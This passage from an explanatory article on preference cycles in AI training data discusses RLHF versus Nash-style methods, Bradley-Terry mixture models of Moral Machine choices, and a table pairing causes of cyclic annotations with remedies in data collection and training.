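A user, however, can stop the process. Ruth, Tomas and Aisha each have a different favourite among A, B and C, and their majorities form a cycle. If Ruth kept drawing answers at random until she got her favourite, A, she would need three on average. If the chatbot instead always moved to the answer that most people prefer to the current one, she would need one answer starting from A, two from B, and three from C, because the chatbot would go through B to reach A. The average over the three starting points is two, and the same holds for Tomas and Aisha.

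Koriyama and Liang also prove that the choice of method hardly matters when cycles are weak. Their solution and the Nash solution then both stay close to ordinary RLHF in which the reward is each answer's average advantage over the original model's answers. The two solutions also differ from RLHF in almost the same way, and two rounds of training capture most of that difference. Results from a small simulation with 20 artificial options were consistent with the proof. If the circular part of moral preferences is as small as it seems to be in Chatbot Arena, developers would gain little from either method.

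### Several rankings instead of one

A single set of scores would average the judgments of people who disagree, so disagreement calls for a model with more than one set. Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture of Bradley-Terry models to Moral Machine choices between single victims, treating each choice as coming from one of the models. Choices in the largest component, 59% of the human total, protect children and pregnant women. Those in the second, 26% of the total, protect law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women. The remaining 15% follow a third pattern.

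The mixture also predicted new comparisons better than a single scale did in most tests, with some of the largest gains on moral dilemmas. But the researchers report those gains for language models, not for people. One of these models, Gemma 4 31B, had a single component, which resembled the largest human one. A developer who used Gemma in place of human annotators would probably lose the 26% view altogether.

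The percentages describe choices and may not correspond to groups of people. The fitting procedure treats each choice as a fresh draw from the mixture and doesn't use who made it. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that pairwise choices alone can't identify different types of annotator. Two imaginary populations show why:

- In the first, half the people rank the options A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A.
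- In the second, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B.

Suppose half of one population ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half ranks them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Both populations split 50 to 50 on every pair, so a mixture model fitted to the pooled choices can distinguish them only through its other assumptions. Researchers can fix this by asking each person to rank at least three options, or by having the same person judge all three pairs and recording who made each judgment.

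A mixture can represent some group cycles but not all of them. For any mixture of rankings, the three probabilities in a cycle can sum to at most two. In the 70% cycle they sum to 2.1, just above that limit, so either some people must hold circular preferences or some error must consistently favour the cycle.

Even with a perfect mixture, the developer still has to decide how to use it. A chatbot could ask users about their priorities and apply the scores that match. A kidney exchange has to choose one patient on everybody's behalf, so it needs a voting rule that people can inspect and dispute.

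### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Cause | How it shows | Change in collection | Change in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answers to close pairs change at random on repetition | Repeat close pairs and allow "undecided" | Keep one scale and add a term for careless answers |
| Position bias | One side wins more often when the same pair appears in both orders | Swap the sides | Add a position term or average the two orders |
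| Sequence effects | Verdicts depend on the cases before them | Shuffle the cases and record their order | Compare or model the different sequences before pooling them |
| Disagreement | Each person is consistent, but people differ | Identify annotators and collect rankings of three or more | Use a mixture or an explicit voting rule |
| Real cycles | The same person repeats the same cycle | Show the choices together and state the differences directly | Use a general preference model if the person stands by the cycle |

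The order in which developers apply these remedies matters. Suppose a fixed layout and a slight position bias have produced a cycle among three equally deserving patients. Bradley-Terry correctly gives the patients equal scores if the numbers of comparisons are equal. A general preference model would reproduce the cycle, and a chatbot trained on it would learn a moral preference that none of the annotators had.
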